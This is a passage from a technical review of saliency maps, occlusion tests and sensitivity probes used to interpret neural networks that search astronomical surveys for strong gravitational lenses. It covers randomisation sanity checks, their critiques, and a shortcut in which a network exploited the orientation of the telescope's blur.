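Jacobs and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for networks that search the Dark Energy Survey for lenses. In four simulated lenses, the central galaxy and the ring were both salient, while in four non-lenses the saliency was spread throughout the image. The OU-200 pictures include no such comparison. It makes sense that a map for "lens" has no clear focus in an image without one, but eight examples can't show how often this happens.

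In *Optimizing machine learning methods to discover strong gravitational lenses*, Vasan G.C., Sheng and colleagues (2023) used Grad-CAM++ with networks that search the Deep Lens Survey, a ground-based survey of 20 square degrees. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and combines the positive ones using weights that vary by position.

| Image | What Grad-CAM++ highlights |
|---|---|
| Simulated lens | The whole arc |
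| Two convincing lens candidates | The arcs, along with unrelated parts of the image |
| Two false positives | Neighbouring objects of similar colour around the central galaxy |

The maps do not highlight the massive galaxy that acts as the lens, which Vasan G.C. and colleagues call curious. The likely reason is how they built their training set. They simulated lenses by adding arcs to survey images of ordinary galaxies, and the non-lenses were the same kinds of galaxies without arcs. A bright central galaxy was therefore equally common in both classes and did not help the network tell them apart. In real observations, though, the central galaxy is useful evidence, because a massive elliptical is much more likely to be a lens than a small spiral.

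The false positives fit this explanation. One was a spiral galaxy with three red objects nearby, and the map highlighted those objects, which lay roughly where multiple images of a single source might appear. Vasan G.C. and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that the network has learned what strong lensing looks like. But the galaxy's high score also suggests that the network has not learned to reliably distinguish lensed images from unrelated objects in similar positions.

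The unrelated regions in the maps of the two lens candidates are harder to explain. The network may respond to them, or they may be an artifact of Grad-CAM++. This network has global average pooling, so each feature map has the same gradient everywhere. If that gradient is negative, Grad-CAM++ drops the whole map, including any evidence against a lens. For example, if two maps with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 have responses of 1 and 3 in the same cell, Grad-CAM gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive part, so it still marks the cell. Making ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the same images would show whether the unrelated regions remain.

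### Knowing where without knowing why

In everyday photographs, the location of the highlighted area can expose flaws in what a network has learned. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of a tiger whose face is the most salient part of the picture. If the map had highlighted the grass instead, it would have exposed a flaw. *Grad-CAM* reports that such maps helped researchers identify biases in datasets, and helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made identical predictions.

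With lenses, the location is less informative because astronomers already expect the arc to matter. They want to know whether the network would still find the lens if the arc were redder, fainter or smaller. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that sharper maps would help much, since they would still show only positions. This seems right for Grad-CAM, which produces one map for all bands combined. Guided backpropagation gives separate values for each band, so it could in principle reveal something about colour. For instance, if it marked an arc in Y but not in H, that would suggest that the network responds to blue light there. Wilde and colleagues don't report the bands separately, and clipping negative signals would make any such difference hard to interpret.

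A map can also highlight the right place while the network uses the wrong property. Wilde and colleagues trained an early network with rotated copies of the non-lenses, and it reached a misleading accuracy of more than 90% by using the orientation of the telescope's blur, which people couldn't see. The blur affects the light of every galaxy and arc, so a saliency map for that network might well have highlighted the arcs and looked reasonable.

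## Do saliency maps show what the network has learned?

A saliency map can show what a network has learned only if a network that had learned something else would produce a different map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by destroying what networks had learned and then making the maps again. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the method that Wilde and colleagues used on OU-200, failed.

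### Maps from networks with random weights

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. Randomising their largest network, the photograph classifier Inception v3, from the output back to the image took 17 steps. They also tested a small CNN and a network made only of dense layers, each trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. In a variant of the test, they randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged.

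They compared the maps before and after in four ways. Two were rank correlations between pixel values, one that included whether a pixel counted for or against the class and one that ignored the sign. The other two compared local patterns and the directions of edges. Comparing gradient maps with pure noise gave values close to zero on all four measures, so a high value indicates a real resemblance.

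Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random. A separate example used a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from one made with completely random weights.

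Two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Integrated gradients does the same with the average gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. After randomisation, both methods' maps still showed the outline of a bird in the photograph, but the signs of the pixel values were scrambled. The correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if signs were counted, but stayed high if they were ignored. People looking at the maps would probably have missed the difference.

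Grad-CAM's success is a little less clear than the summary suggests. On the measure of local patterns, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep this measure high whatever the network has learned.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digits and clothes and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, and their Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence, so someone who saw only such a map would have no reason to suspect that the network couldn't recognise digits.

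### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

According to Adebayo and colleagues, *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image, and that under certain conditions it does so even with random weights.

The last step back to the pixels shows how this happens. Within each patch of the image, the map is a sum of the first-layer kernels that responded there, each multiplied by the signal that reached it from above. Take a patch of two pixels, one bright and one dark, and four kernels:

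| Kernel | Response to the patch (1, 0) | Passes the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| (1, −1) | 1 | Yes |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | No |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | No |

If the signal from the layer above is 1 for both active kernels, their sum is (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. Ordinary backpropagation can also send 1 to the first kernel and −1 to the second. The sum is then (0, 2), which marks the dark pixel. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, so it would keep only the first kernel and give (1, 1).

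With only two active kernels the copy is imperfect, but with many kernels the errors average out. For kernels with normally distributed random weights, the average of all those that respond to a patch *x* is

0.8 × x / |x|,

where |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The map is therefore proportional to the patch. Dividing by |x| also brings out edges. Leaving aside the factor of 0.8, an evenly lit patch of 5 by 5 pixels gives 0.2 per pixel regardless of its brightness. If two columns have a brightness of 1 and the other three have 0.1, the bright pixels get 0.31 and the dark ones 0.03.

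Trained kernels aren't random, and OU-200's first layer has only 50 of them for patches of 100 numbers, so its copy would be rougher. But if we ignore the constants that kernels add, each active kernel overlaps positively with the patch, so any sum of active kernels with positive multipliers must too.

The same clipping also makes the map forget which class it is supposed to explain. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the maps from guided backpropagation and most related methods did not depend on the weights of later layers. A calculation for wide layers with random weights shows why. If two signals arrive at an angle θ to each other, the cosine of the angle between them after the next layer and its clipping is

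(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

A cosine of 1 means that the two signals have the same pattern, and −1 means that they are exact opposites. Suppose the signals for "lens" and "non-lens" start as exact opposites:

| ReLUs passed on the way back | Ordinary gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.49 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.68 |
| 7 | −1 | 0.78 |

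By this estimate, an untrained OU-200, which has seven ReLUs, would produce guided maps for "lens" and "non-lens" that look much alike. The estimate ignores pooling and the small size of the layers. Training may make the maps differ more.

### An arc is a bright edge

Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which marks sudden changes in brightness without using a network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They trace the resemblance to convolution, using a network with one kernel, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the kernel weights from the nearby positions where the kernel responds. In an evenly lit area, the kernel responds either everywhere or nowhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the kernel responds at some positions and not others, so the gradient changes.

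This happens with a faint strip of sky crossed by an arc two pixels wide. The kernel here has the arbitrary weights 2, −3 and 2:

| | Sky | Sky | Arc | Arc | Sky | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The arc stands out clearly even though this kernel is untrained. Even plain gradients can therefore highlight an arc for reasons unrelated to lensing, at least in a very shallow network.

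This weakens the evidence from OU-200. An arc is a bright edge on a dark sky, so an edge detector would mark it whatever the network had learned. The way Wilde and colleagues display their maps adds to the problem. They show the original image wherever the Guided Grad-CAM value passes a threshold, and Adebayo and colleagues found that multiplying a photograph by the output of an edge detector produces a picture much like a Guided Grad-CAM map.

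The parts of the image that Guided Grad-CAM leaves out could be more informative. An edge detector would also outline the central galaxy and its neighbours, so if a map marks only the arc, something else must be isolating it, perhaps the Grad-CAM half of the product. However, OU-200's Grad-CAM cells are too coarse to separate a typical ring from the galaxy inside it. In SDSS J0946+1006, the map mainly marked the brightest arc and only a small part of the fainter lens, as an edge detector with a threshold would.

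### How to run the test on a lens finder

Wilde and colleagues report no randomisation test. It would be cheap to run on OU-200:

1. Choose simulated lenses, spirals and other non-lenses, and make gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM maps for each.
2. Replace the weights of the last dense layer with random ones, drawn the same way as before training, and make the maps again.
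3. Continue one layer at a time until the first convolution is random as well.
4. Compare each map with its original, and also with the output of an edge detector.

A comparison of two saliency maps should include only the pixels that contain light. Suppose 5% of the pixels do, and the two maps give those pixels unrelated values between 0 and 1 and give the dark sky zero. The Pearson correlation over the whole image would still be 0.74, because both maps are zero in the same places.

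Shuffling the labels would be harder. Even with the correct labels, OU-200 found only 40% of the lenses in its own training set, so it probably couldn't memorise tens of thousands of random labels. Training on a few thousand images without dropout might work.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorted the results of the sanity checks. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map marks the digit. An untrained network's map may mark it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. Getting the same map from the trained and untrained networks would then be weak evidence about the method. They suspect a similar effect in photographs with one centred object.

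They express the objection in the language of causal inference. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test, so it can create a misleading link between the network and the map. To remove this influence, they average over tasks:

effect = Σ (map from the network trained on task t − map from the untrained network) × P(t | image).

P(t | image) is the probability that the image came from task *t*. They then designed tasks in which a correct map should look different from an untrained network's:

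- **Half digits.** The network had to tell complete digits from ones with the bottom half missing.
- **Digits with shapes.** Some pictures also contained a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs.** Each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only one of them determined the label. Accuracy was about 77%.

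Guided backpropagation did well on all three tests. On the images of digits with shapes, the maps marked whichever object the network had learned to identify. On the pairs of photographs, a trained network's map marked only the espresso, while an untrained network's map marked both photographs.

These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But the evidence is a set of example maps with no measure of similarity, and it covers only plain gradients and guided backpropagation. The averaging also makes the test easy to pass, because a method needs to respond to training on only one of the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the revised test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

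A lens image contains a central galaxy, perhaps an arc and often some neighbours, so it resembles their pictures with several objects more than it resembles a single digit. Guided backpropagation may therefore work better on lenses than it did on Adebayo and colleagues' images. Their method suggests a direct check. A simulator could add arcs to half of a set of galaxies and bright stars to an independently chosen half. One network would learn to find the arcs and another the stars. In images with both, a reliable map should mark the arc for the first network and the star for the second.

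Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes from this dispute, in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, that a failed test shows only that the network's architecture is enough to produce convincing pictures for that combination of method and task, not that the method generally ignores the weights. That is still a good reason to test a saliency method on a lens finder before using it.

Binder and colleagues (2023) criticise the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They show that maps without any information can score very well. For instance, a program that outputs new random noise each time passes perfectly because its maps always change. They also show that units with large activations are likely to keep contributing strongly to the output after the layers above them are randomised. In OU-200, a bright arc could still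 produce the largest feature map values after both dense layers were randomised, so even a faithful map might still mark it. This is a fair objection to ranking methods by how much their maps change, but it is a weaker defence of the X-ray maps, which hardly changed after every weight was randomised.

### Can a score identify the best map?

If looking at maps is unreliable, one could try measuring their accuracy instead. Common measures remove pixels in order of importance and record the average fall in the class score. If the score starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.6 and then 0.4 after two removals, the falls are 0 (before any removal), 0.3 and 0.5, with an average of 0.27. A better map should give a larger average fall when the most important pixels are removed first, and a smaller one when the least important are removed first.

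In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that these measures disagree. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images, using one CNN that classified small photographs with 86% accuracy. When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient × input scored best if they replaced each removed pixel with the average colour, but another method scored best if they used a random colour. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector scored best, although it uses no information from the network.

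The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this consistency with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. They stress that results from one network and one dataset can show only that such measures may fail.

Part of the reason is that filling pixels with an average colour reduces the contrast of an edge without removing it. The choice of filling would affect lens images differently. Their average colour is close to dark sky, so it would erase an arc fairly cleanly. Random colours would scatter bright points over the sky, which a lens finder might treat as new sources. HiResCAM did better than occlusion on prostate images in the same kind of removal test, so that result would need checking with other fillings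 too.

The main finding about guided backpropagation still holds despite these objections. Its maps can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing, so an arc in such a map isn't evidence of learning by itself. Grad-CAM maps more plausibly depend on the weights, but passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map may change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

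Astronomers have started to use these tests to choose methods. Benitez-Walz, Mes and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive learning of extragalactic stellar streams*, trained networks without labels on 38,334 galaxy images to find the faint trails of stars that large galaxies pull out of small ones. They used plain gradients because these had passed both tests, and called the method robust for visual interpretation, a stronger claim than the tests support. They also averaged the maps over the whole dataset, because the map for a single image marked too many features to show whether the network was responding to a trail.

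The averaged maps differed between two ways of scaling brightness. Under a new scaling that turns most of the central galaxy into a uniform patch of maximum brightness, strong gradients covered a region about 50 pixels wide in the middle of the 256-pixel images, compared with about 20 under a standard scaling. Benitez-Walz and colleagues conclude that the network takes less information from the central galaxy under the new scaling. This can be consistent with the wider region of strong gradients, because a strong gradient means only that changing those pixels would have a large effect. If the pixels are at maximum brightness in nearly every image, they rarely vary between images. A gradient map can therefore mark an area that does little to distinguish one real galaxy from another.

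### The network that read the telescope's blur

A saliency map would be especially valuable if it could expose a spurious cue. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a spurious cue as a feature that correlates strongly with the label in a dataset but has no causal relation to it. Its example is a network that recognises cars by the highway in the background. Such a network can do very well on test images from the same source and fail on images from elsewhere.

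Wilde and colleagues created such a cue by accident. About 72% of their training images showed lenses, so they balanced the classes by adding altered copies of only the non-lenses. They rotated each non-lens image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, then flipped it and rotated it again.

The network could infer the label from the point spread function (PSF), the shape into which a telescope blurs a point of light. Euclid's simulated PSF has a roughly three-fold symmetry, so it looks about the same after a turn of 120 degrees but different after a quarter turn. The rotated copies therefore had the PSF in a different orientation from the unaltered images. People couldn't see the difference, but the network used it to classify the unaltered images as lenses and the copies as non-lenses.

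Wilde and colleagues report a spurious accuracy above 90%, and orientation alone could produce roughly that figure. If there were 72 lenses and 28 non-lenses, with seven altered copies of each non-lens, there would be 296 images. A network that used only orientation would misclassify the 28 original non-lenses and get everything else right, for an accuracy of 90.5%. This assumes that they kept every copy, which would have left about three non-lenses for every lens. On a test set without copies, the same network would classify every image as a lens.

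Besides replacing the copies with class weights, they suggest giving the network the detector's orientation, which might make it possible to use rotated images again. Rotating lenses and non-lenses in the same way would also have removed the clue, though not the imbalance.

Wilde and colleagues describe a pattern in the classifications that separated the altered images from the unaltered ones. They don't credit a saliency map with the discovery. A map might well not have revealed the problem, since the blur affects the arcs too. Rotating a few test images by 90 degrees and scoring them again would have exposed the shortcut directly, because the network would have classified the same object differently.

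In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by planting artefacts in training images so that the networks verifiably relied on them. They then asked whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested, including saliency maps, were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps could also wrongly suggest that a network relied on an artefact. The PSF shortcut was both unsuspected and invisible, the two conditions that made detection hardest in these experiments.

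Looking for shortcuts in the training procedure before training begins can be more effective. Benitez-Walz and colleagues realised that the network could tell their four scaling settings apart, so they gave each image a 30% chance of receiving a randomly chosen one. They also added artificial stars to the training images to make the network less sensitive to real ones. To keep it from learning to recognise the fakes, they gave them the same blur they had measured in each image and band.

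### What a map leaves open

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that gradient-based maps show where small changes would affect the output, but not which parts of the image are enough to produce it, which is what people usually want to know. For example, if either of two arcs is enough for a high lens score, neither is necessary, and a gradient map doesn't show this.

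Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small region that preserves the output. It keeps the pixels inside the region and replaces the rest with a mixture of a blurred version of the image and a heavily distorted one. Over 2,000 steps, it adjusts the region to minimise

(change in the output) + λ × (size budget of the region),

where λ determines how strongly it favours small regions. In tests on photographs, networks with different architectures often needed different regions, although the regions preserved their outputs about equally well.

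SEAMS could show whether an arc is enough for a lens finder to give a high score without the central galaxy. The replacement pixels would have to be chosen carefully, because the distortions include swirls, which could make an ordinary elliptical galaxy look like an arc, and blurring might leave the outline of a large ring intact. Trędowicz and colleagues also evaluate the method partly by adding and removing pixels in order of importance, so the doubts about such measures apply here too.

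*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proves a mathematical limit on methods that are complete and linear. For reasonably flexible networks, such methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how the score responds to changes near the image. A method is complete if its pixel values add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for a reference, such as a blank image. It is linear if, when one network's score is the sum of two other networks' scores, its map is also the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, another widely used method.

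Suppose two lens finders score an image only by the brightness of its arc, and both give 0.1 without the arc and 0.8 at its actual brightness of 0.6. A complete method has to assign the arc 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in both cases. The first network's score may still be rising as the arc gets brighter, while the second's may have peaked at a brightness of 0.5 and be falling. The value of 0.7 therefore doesn't show whether a slightly fainter arc would score higher or lower.

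The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM, because their values don't add up to the score in this way. Being exempt doesn't make them more reliable in general. A plain gradient would distinguish the two networks in this example, but only for very small changes in brightness. The theorem also concerns what the methods it covers can guarantee, so a particular map may still be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the network repeatedly on inputs changed to answer it. For example, an astronomer can find out whether a lens finder would miss a fainter arc by dimming the arc and checking the score.

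## What do occlusion and controlled changes to the image show?

Gradient-based maps estimate how the score would respond to a slight change in the image. Changing the image and running the network again measures the response directly. Wilde and colleagues did this by covering small patches of their images. Jacobs and colleagues changed the colour, sharpness and noise of whole test sets for two networks that had searched the Dark Energy Survey (DES).

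### Covering one patch at a time

An occlusion map takes four steps:

1. Score the unaltered image.
2. Cover one small patch and score the image again.
3. Record the change in the lens score at the position of the patch.
4. Uncover the patch, move to the next position and repeat until every part of the image has had its turn.

For OU-66, the patch was a single pixel, which takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 extra runs per image. For OU-200, the patch was 4 by 4 pixels and moved four pixels at a time, which takes 2,500 extra runs. In the published maps, blue marks patches that lowered the lens score when covered, and red marks patches that raised it.

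OU-200 needed a larger patch because resampling spreads each near-infrared pixel over about 3 by 3 smaller ones, so a smaller patch would leave part of the original pixel's information visible. Even a 4 by 4 patch does not always cover a whole original pixel. If the original pixels start at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, a patch from position 4 to 7 covers only two thirds of each of two neighbouring pixels. A patch five pixels wide would always cover at least one completely.

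In simulated lenses with high scores, the maps for both networks tend to mark arcs and rings in blue, which means that covering them lowers the score. There are also maps of spiral galaxies, which the Guided Grad-CAM pictures don't include. These mark the spiral arms in red, which means that covering them raises the score. An untrained network's score might also change more when a bright arc is covered than when dark sky is, but the direction of the change would be arbitrary. The opposite signs for arcs and arms are therefore better evidence of learning than the highlighted arcs in Guided Grad-CAM.

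Wilde and colleagues infer that the network uses an arc's context and doesn't classify every arc as lensing. That is possible, but spiral arms also differ from simulated arcs in properties such as width and colour, so the network may be able to tell them apart without the context. Pasting a simulated arc onto a spiral galaxy, and a piece of spiral arm next to an elliptical, would help separate the two explanations.

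The maps of known lenses are less tidy. In SL2S J02176-0513 the arc is blue, but its boundary is strongly red, as if the sky beside the arc were evidence against a lens. Covering the sky may cause this red boundary. With the edge kernel described earlier, an arc of brightness 0.8 next to sky of brightness 0.1 gives a response of 3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 2.1. A black patch over the sky raises the response to 2.4 because it increases the contrast at the edge, though Wilde and colleagues don't state which value replaced the covered pixels. In SDSS J0946+1006, one arc is mainly evidence for a lens and the opposite arc mainly evidence against it. Wilde and colleagues attribute this to the lensed features being small relative to the patch.

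Non-lenses typically have a red centre surrounded by a faint, broken blue ring about 10 arcseconds across. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the network responds to light there because many training lenses had rings of this size in the middle of the image. This seems to conflict with their statement that the training lenses could be anywhere in the image.

The faint ring may also be a very small effect. Each map has its own colour scale, so the largest change gets the strongest colour whether the score moved by 0.5 or by 0.0005. A given change in the logits also moves the softmax score less when the score is close to 1. Suppose that covering an arc reduces the difference between the logits, *a* − *b*, by 1. The score for J1148+1930, which OU-200 scored at 0.995, would fall by only 0.008, while the score for SDSS J0946+1006, which started at 0.823, would fall by 0.19. Maps of *a* − *b* on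 a common scale would allow comparisons between images.

### When either of two arcs is enough

For some simulated double rings with scores of about 0.99 or more, covering most parts of the image lowers the score only slightly, and by roughly the same amount wherever the patch is. Only a few positions in the centre or along the arcs have a large effect. HSC J142449-005322 also has large rings, but its map highlights the four images of a lensed quasar (the bright core of a distant galaxy) instead of the rings. Wilde and colleagues suggest that OU-200 may mistake each quasar image for a small ring, or that the large rings may extend so far that the network can compensate when a patch covers any one part of them.

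Compensation of this kind can hide a feature's importance. For example, two simplified networks could be given an image with two equally bright arcs. The first adds the evidence from both arcs, so *a* − *b* starts at −4 and rises by 8 for each visible arc. The second uses only the strongest arc, as max pooling might, so *a* − *b* is 4 if at least one arc is visible and −4 if neither is.

| Covered | First network: a − b | Lens score | Second network: a − b | Lens score |
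|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0.99999 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Left arc | 4 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Right arc | 4 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Both arcs | −4 | 0.02 | −4 | 0.02 |

Covering the arcs one at a time changes the score by at most 0.02, although both networks reject the image when both arcs are covered. Recording *a* − *b* would reveal the arcs in the first network, where each contributes 8. It wouldn't reveal them in the second, which requires covering both arcs at once. Trying all pairs takes a lot of computation, since OU-200's 2,500 patches form about 3.1 million pairs per image. It is more practical to cover a region chosen for its physical meaning, such as everything at the same distance from the central galaxy.

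### The sensitivity probe

Jacobs and colleagues used this kind of covering as part of a broader method that they call a sensitivity probe. They group test images by one property, such as the brightness of the lensed source, with a few hundred images per group. For each image they record the score *s* for the correct class, so a perfect network would score 1 on lenses and non-lenses alike. They then compare the mean score of each group:

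mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

If the property isn't in a catalogue, researchers change the images by known amounts, for instance by adding noise, and compare the classifier's mean score at each amount.

Two groups of lenses can have the same mean score even when a search finds a different fraction of each. If every lens in a group scores 0.8, a search with a threshold of 0.9 finds none of them. If 80% of the lenses score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is also 0.8, but the same search finds 80% of them. Jacobs and colleagues therefore also report the standard deviation, which is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

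The two networks have the same basic design, with ten convolutional layers and over 12 million adjustable numbers. Both learned from about 150,000 simulated lenses, made by adding artificial arcs to survey images of real elliptical galaxies. They learned from different non-lenses. Network A's were elliptical galaxies without arcs, while Network B's were random objects from the survey, including ellipticals, spirals, mergers and stars.

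### Colour and sharpness

To test colour, Jacobs and colleagues multiplied each of three bands by a separate random factor with a mean of 1. Both networks' mean scores for simulated lenses stayed above 0.9 until the standard deviation of the factors exceeded 0.2, then dropped quickly. On an equal mixture of lenses and non-lenses, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 75% at a standard deviation of 0.5.

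Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned the colours of typical lenses and may give low scores to lenses with red sources. The test supports the first conclusion better than the second, because each factor applied to the whole image. If the central galaxy is four times as bright in red light as in green, and the arc is equally bright in both, halving the green light changes these ratios from four and one to eight and two. The galaxy's ratio is still four times the arc's, so the colour contrast between them doesn't change. The test therefore doesn't show whether a network needs a blue ring around a red centre, as the Deep Dream images suggested for the OU networks. Recolouring only the arc would test this.

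Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their colour changes aren't astrophysically meaningful. Some are physically impossible. If the factors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of them are negative, and a negative factor makes every galaxy in that band darker than the sky around it. With three bands, this would affect about 7% of the images, unless the software prevented it.

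To test the effect of sharpness, they simulated new lenses with PSFs about 0.6 to 3 times as wide as in training. Wider PSFs lowered the scores, much more for network B than for network A. Narrower PSFs also lowered both networks' scores, even though sharper images show arcs more clearly. Like the OU network that learned the orientation of the blur, these networks depended too much on the PSF of their training images.

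This probably affected a real search. The training simulations had a PSF of about 1 arcsecond, but the survey images that the networks searched had a PSF of about 0.8 arcseconds. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the search may have missed several lenses as a result, and they recommend training with a wider range of PSFs.

One of the two sets of simulations used real central galaxies, so only the arcs had the new PSF. The networks may therefore have responded to arcs that were sharper than the galaxies beside them, a mismatch no telescope would produce. The other set used simulated galaxies as well, which avoids the mismatch but makes the galaxies less realistic.

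### Noise, brightness and ring size

As the noise added to the images increased, network A's scores moved towards 0.5 for both lenses and non-lenses, while network B classified more and more images as non-lenses. With equal numbers of lenses and non-lenses, the two networks have about the same accuracy, but Jacobs and colleagues prefer network B's response because lenses are rare. In a survey, a network that scores every noisy image near 0.5 would produce many false alarms.

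Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, which are higher for fainter objects. A difference of one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 in brightness. Network A's scores dropped significantly for sources fainter than magnitude 21.5 in the g band (green light), and at a threshold of 0.9 it would probably find few lenses with sources fainter than 22. Network B became less accurate at a similar brightness, though the trend was less clear. The networks differed more on central galaxies. Network A did poorly on very bright ones, especially those brighter than magnitude 19 in the r band (red light), while network B did poorly on those fainter than 21.

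These limits are approximate. Jacobs and colleagues describe a test set with central galaxies between magnitudes 19 and 21. That range excludes the bright galaxies that were difficult for network A and the faint ones that were difficult for network B. However, their summary table gives a range two magnitudes fainter.

The size of the Einstein ring made little difference to the scores between 1.0 and 2.7 arcseconds. For network B, a straight line fitted to the mean scores had a slope consistent with zero, but the scores rose slightly up to 1.75 arcseconds and then fell, and these changes can cancel out in a straight-line fit. The test didn't include rings smaller than 1 arcsecond, so the result doesn't apply to Euclid, where the typical radius is 0.85 arcseconds and some networks favour particular sizes.

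### Removing a ring or a disk

To find out where in the image the evidence lies, Jacobs and colleagues set all the pixels in a ring around the centre to zero and repeated this with rings of different radii. The effect was largest when they removed the light between 1.3 and 2.1 arcseconds, which lowered accuracy on simulated lenses to about 75%. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for rings with radii from 0.5 to 1.7 arcseconds. (They give the width of the ring as five pixels in one place and three in another. Only three fits these numbers, because a DES pixel is 0.263 arcseconds wide.)

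Covering a ring lowers accuracy most when its radius matches the typical Einstein radius of lenses found in DES, so the networks evidently rely on lensed light. Covering a ring also hides arcs on opposite sides of the galaxy at once, which largely solves the problem in the two-arc example. Accuracy didn't fall further, perhaps because an Einstein ring with a radius of 2.5 arcseconds loses little light when the covered area ends at 2.1, and because the telescope's blur spreads some light from smaller rings beyond it.

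Covering a whole disk removes the central galaxy as well. Network A's mean score for lenses was still 0.85 with a disk of radius 0.9 arcseconds, but only 0.12 with a radius of 2 arcseconds. Jacobs and colleagues say in one passage that about 85% of the relevant information lies within 1 arcsecond, and in another that 90% lies within 2 arcseconds. The second figure fits the scores, but they seem to have reached the first by mistaking the score that remained for the score that was lost. Neither figure strictly measures information, because the effect of removing one region depends on what else is missing.

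Grad-CAM suggested a wider region than the disk test for two example lenses, with high values several arcseconds from the centre. The disk test is the better guide to how far from the centre the networks use information, because Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the image. But the disk test averages over many lenses, while each Grad-CAM map describes only one, so the difference doesn't show that those two maps were wrong.

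Neither the rings nor the disks affected the scores of non-lenses. This makes sense if the networks recognise a non-lens mainly by the absence of an arc, since covering part of an image can't easily create one. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes the same limitation for brain or body scans without a tumour, where hiding parts of the scan reveals little about why a network found nothing. The result is also a reason for caution about the red spiral arms in the OU maps. They show which way the score moved, but the change may have been tiny.

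### What the non-lens examples taught the networks

Networks A and B learned from the same lenses, so their different non-lenses are the most likely reason for their different behaviour.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lenses in training | Ellipticals without arcs | Random survey objects |
| Very noisy lenses | Scores near 0.5 | Classified as non-lenses |
| Very noisy non-lenses | Scores near 0.5 | Classified as non-lenses with more confidence |
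| Heavily blurred non-lenses | Increasingly classified as lenses | Scores near 0.5 |
| Disk radius at which most lenses are lost | 1.5 arcseconds | Just over 1 arcsecond |

For network A, the arc was the only reliable difference between the classes, because both contained the same kind of galaxy. The network still scored fairly high with the central 0.9 arcseconds covered, which is consistent with this, since a disk of that size hides much of the galaxy but leaves many arcs visible. Network B could also use the galaxy, because large ellipticals were more common among its lenses than its non-lenses. That may be why its scores fell sooner as the disk grew.

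The responses to noise and blur have a similar explanation. Network B's random objects probably included many faint ones, so an image without clear features resembled its non-lenses. Network A was trained on only one kind of non-lens, and a heavily blurred elliptical no longer resembled it. Slight blur even raised network A's scores for real lens candidates, but Jacobs and colleagues warn that this isn't an improvement, because false positives would also increase.

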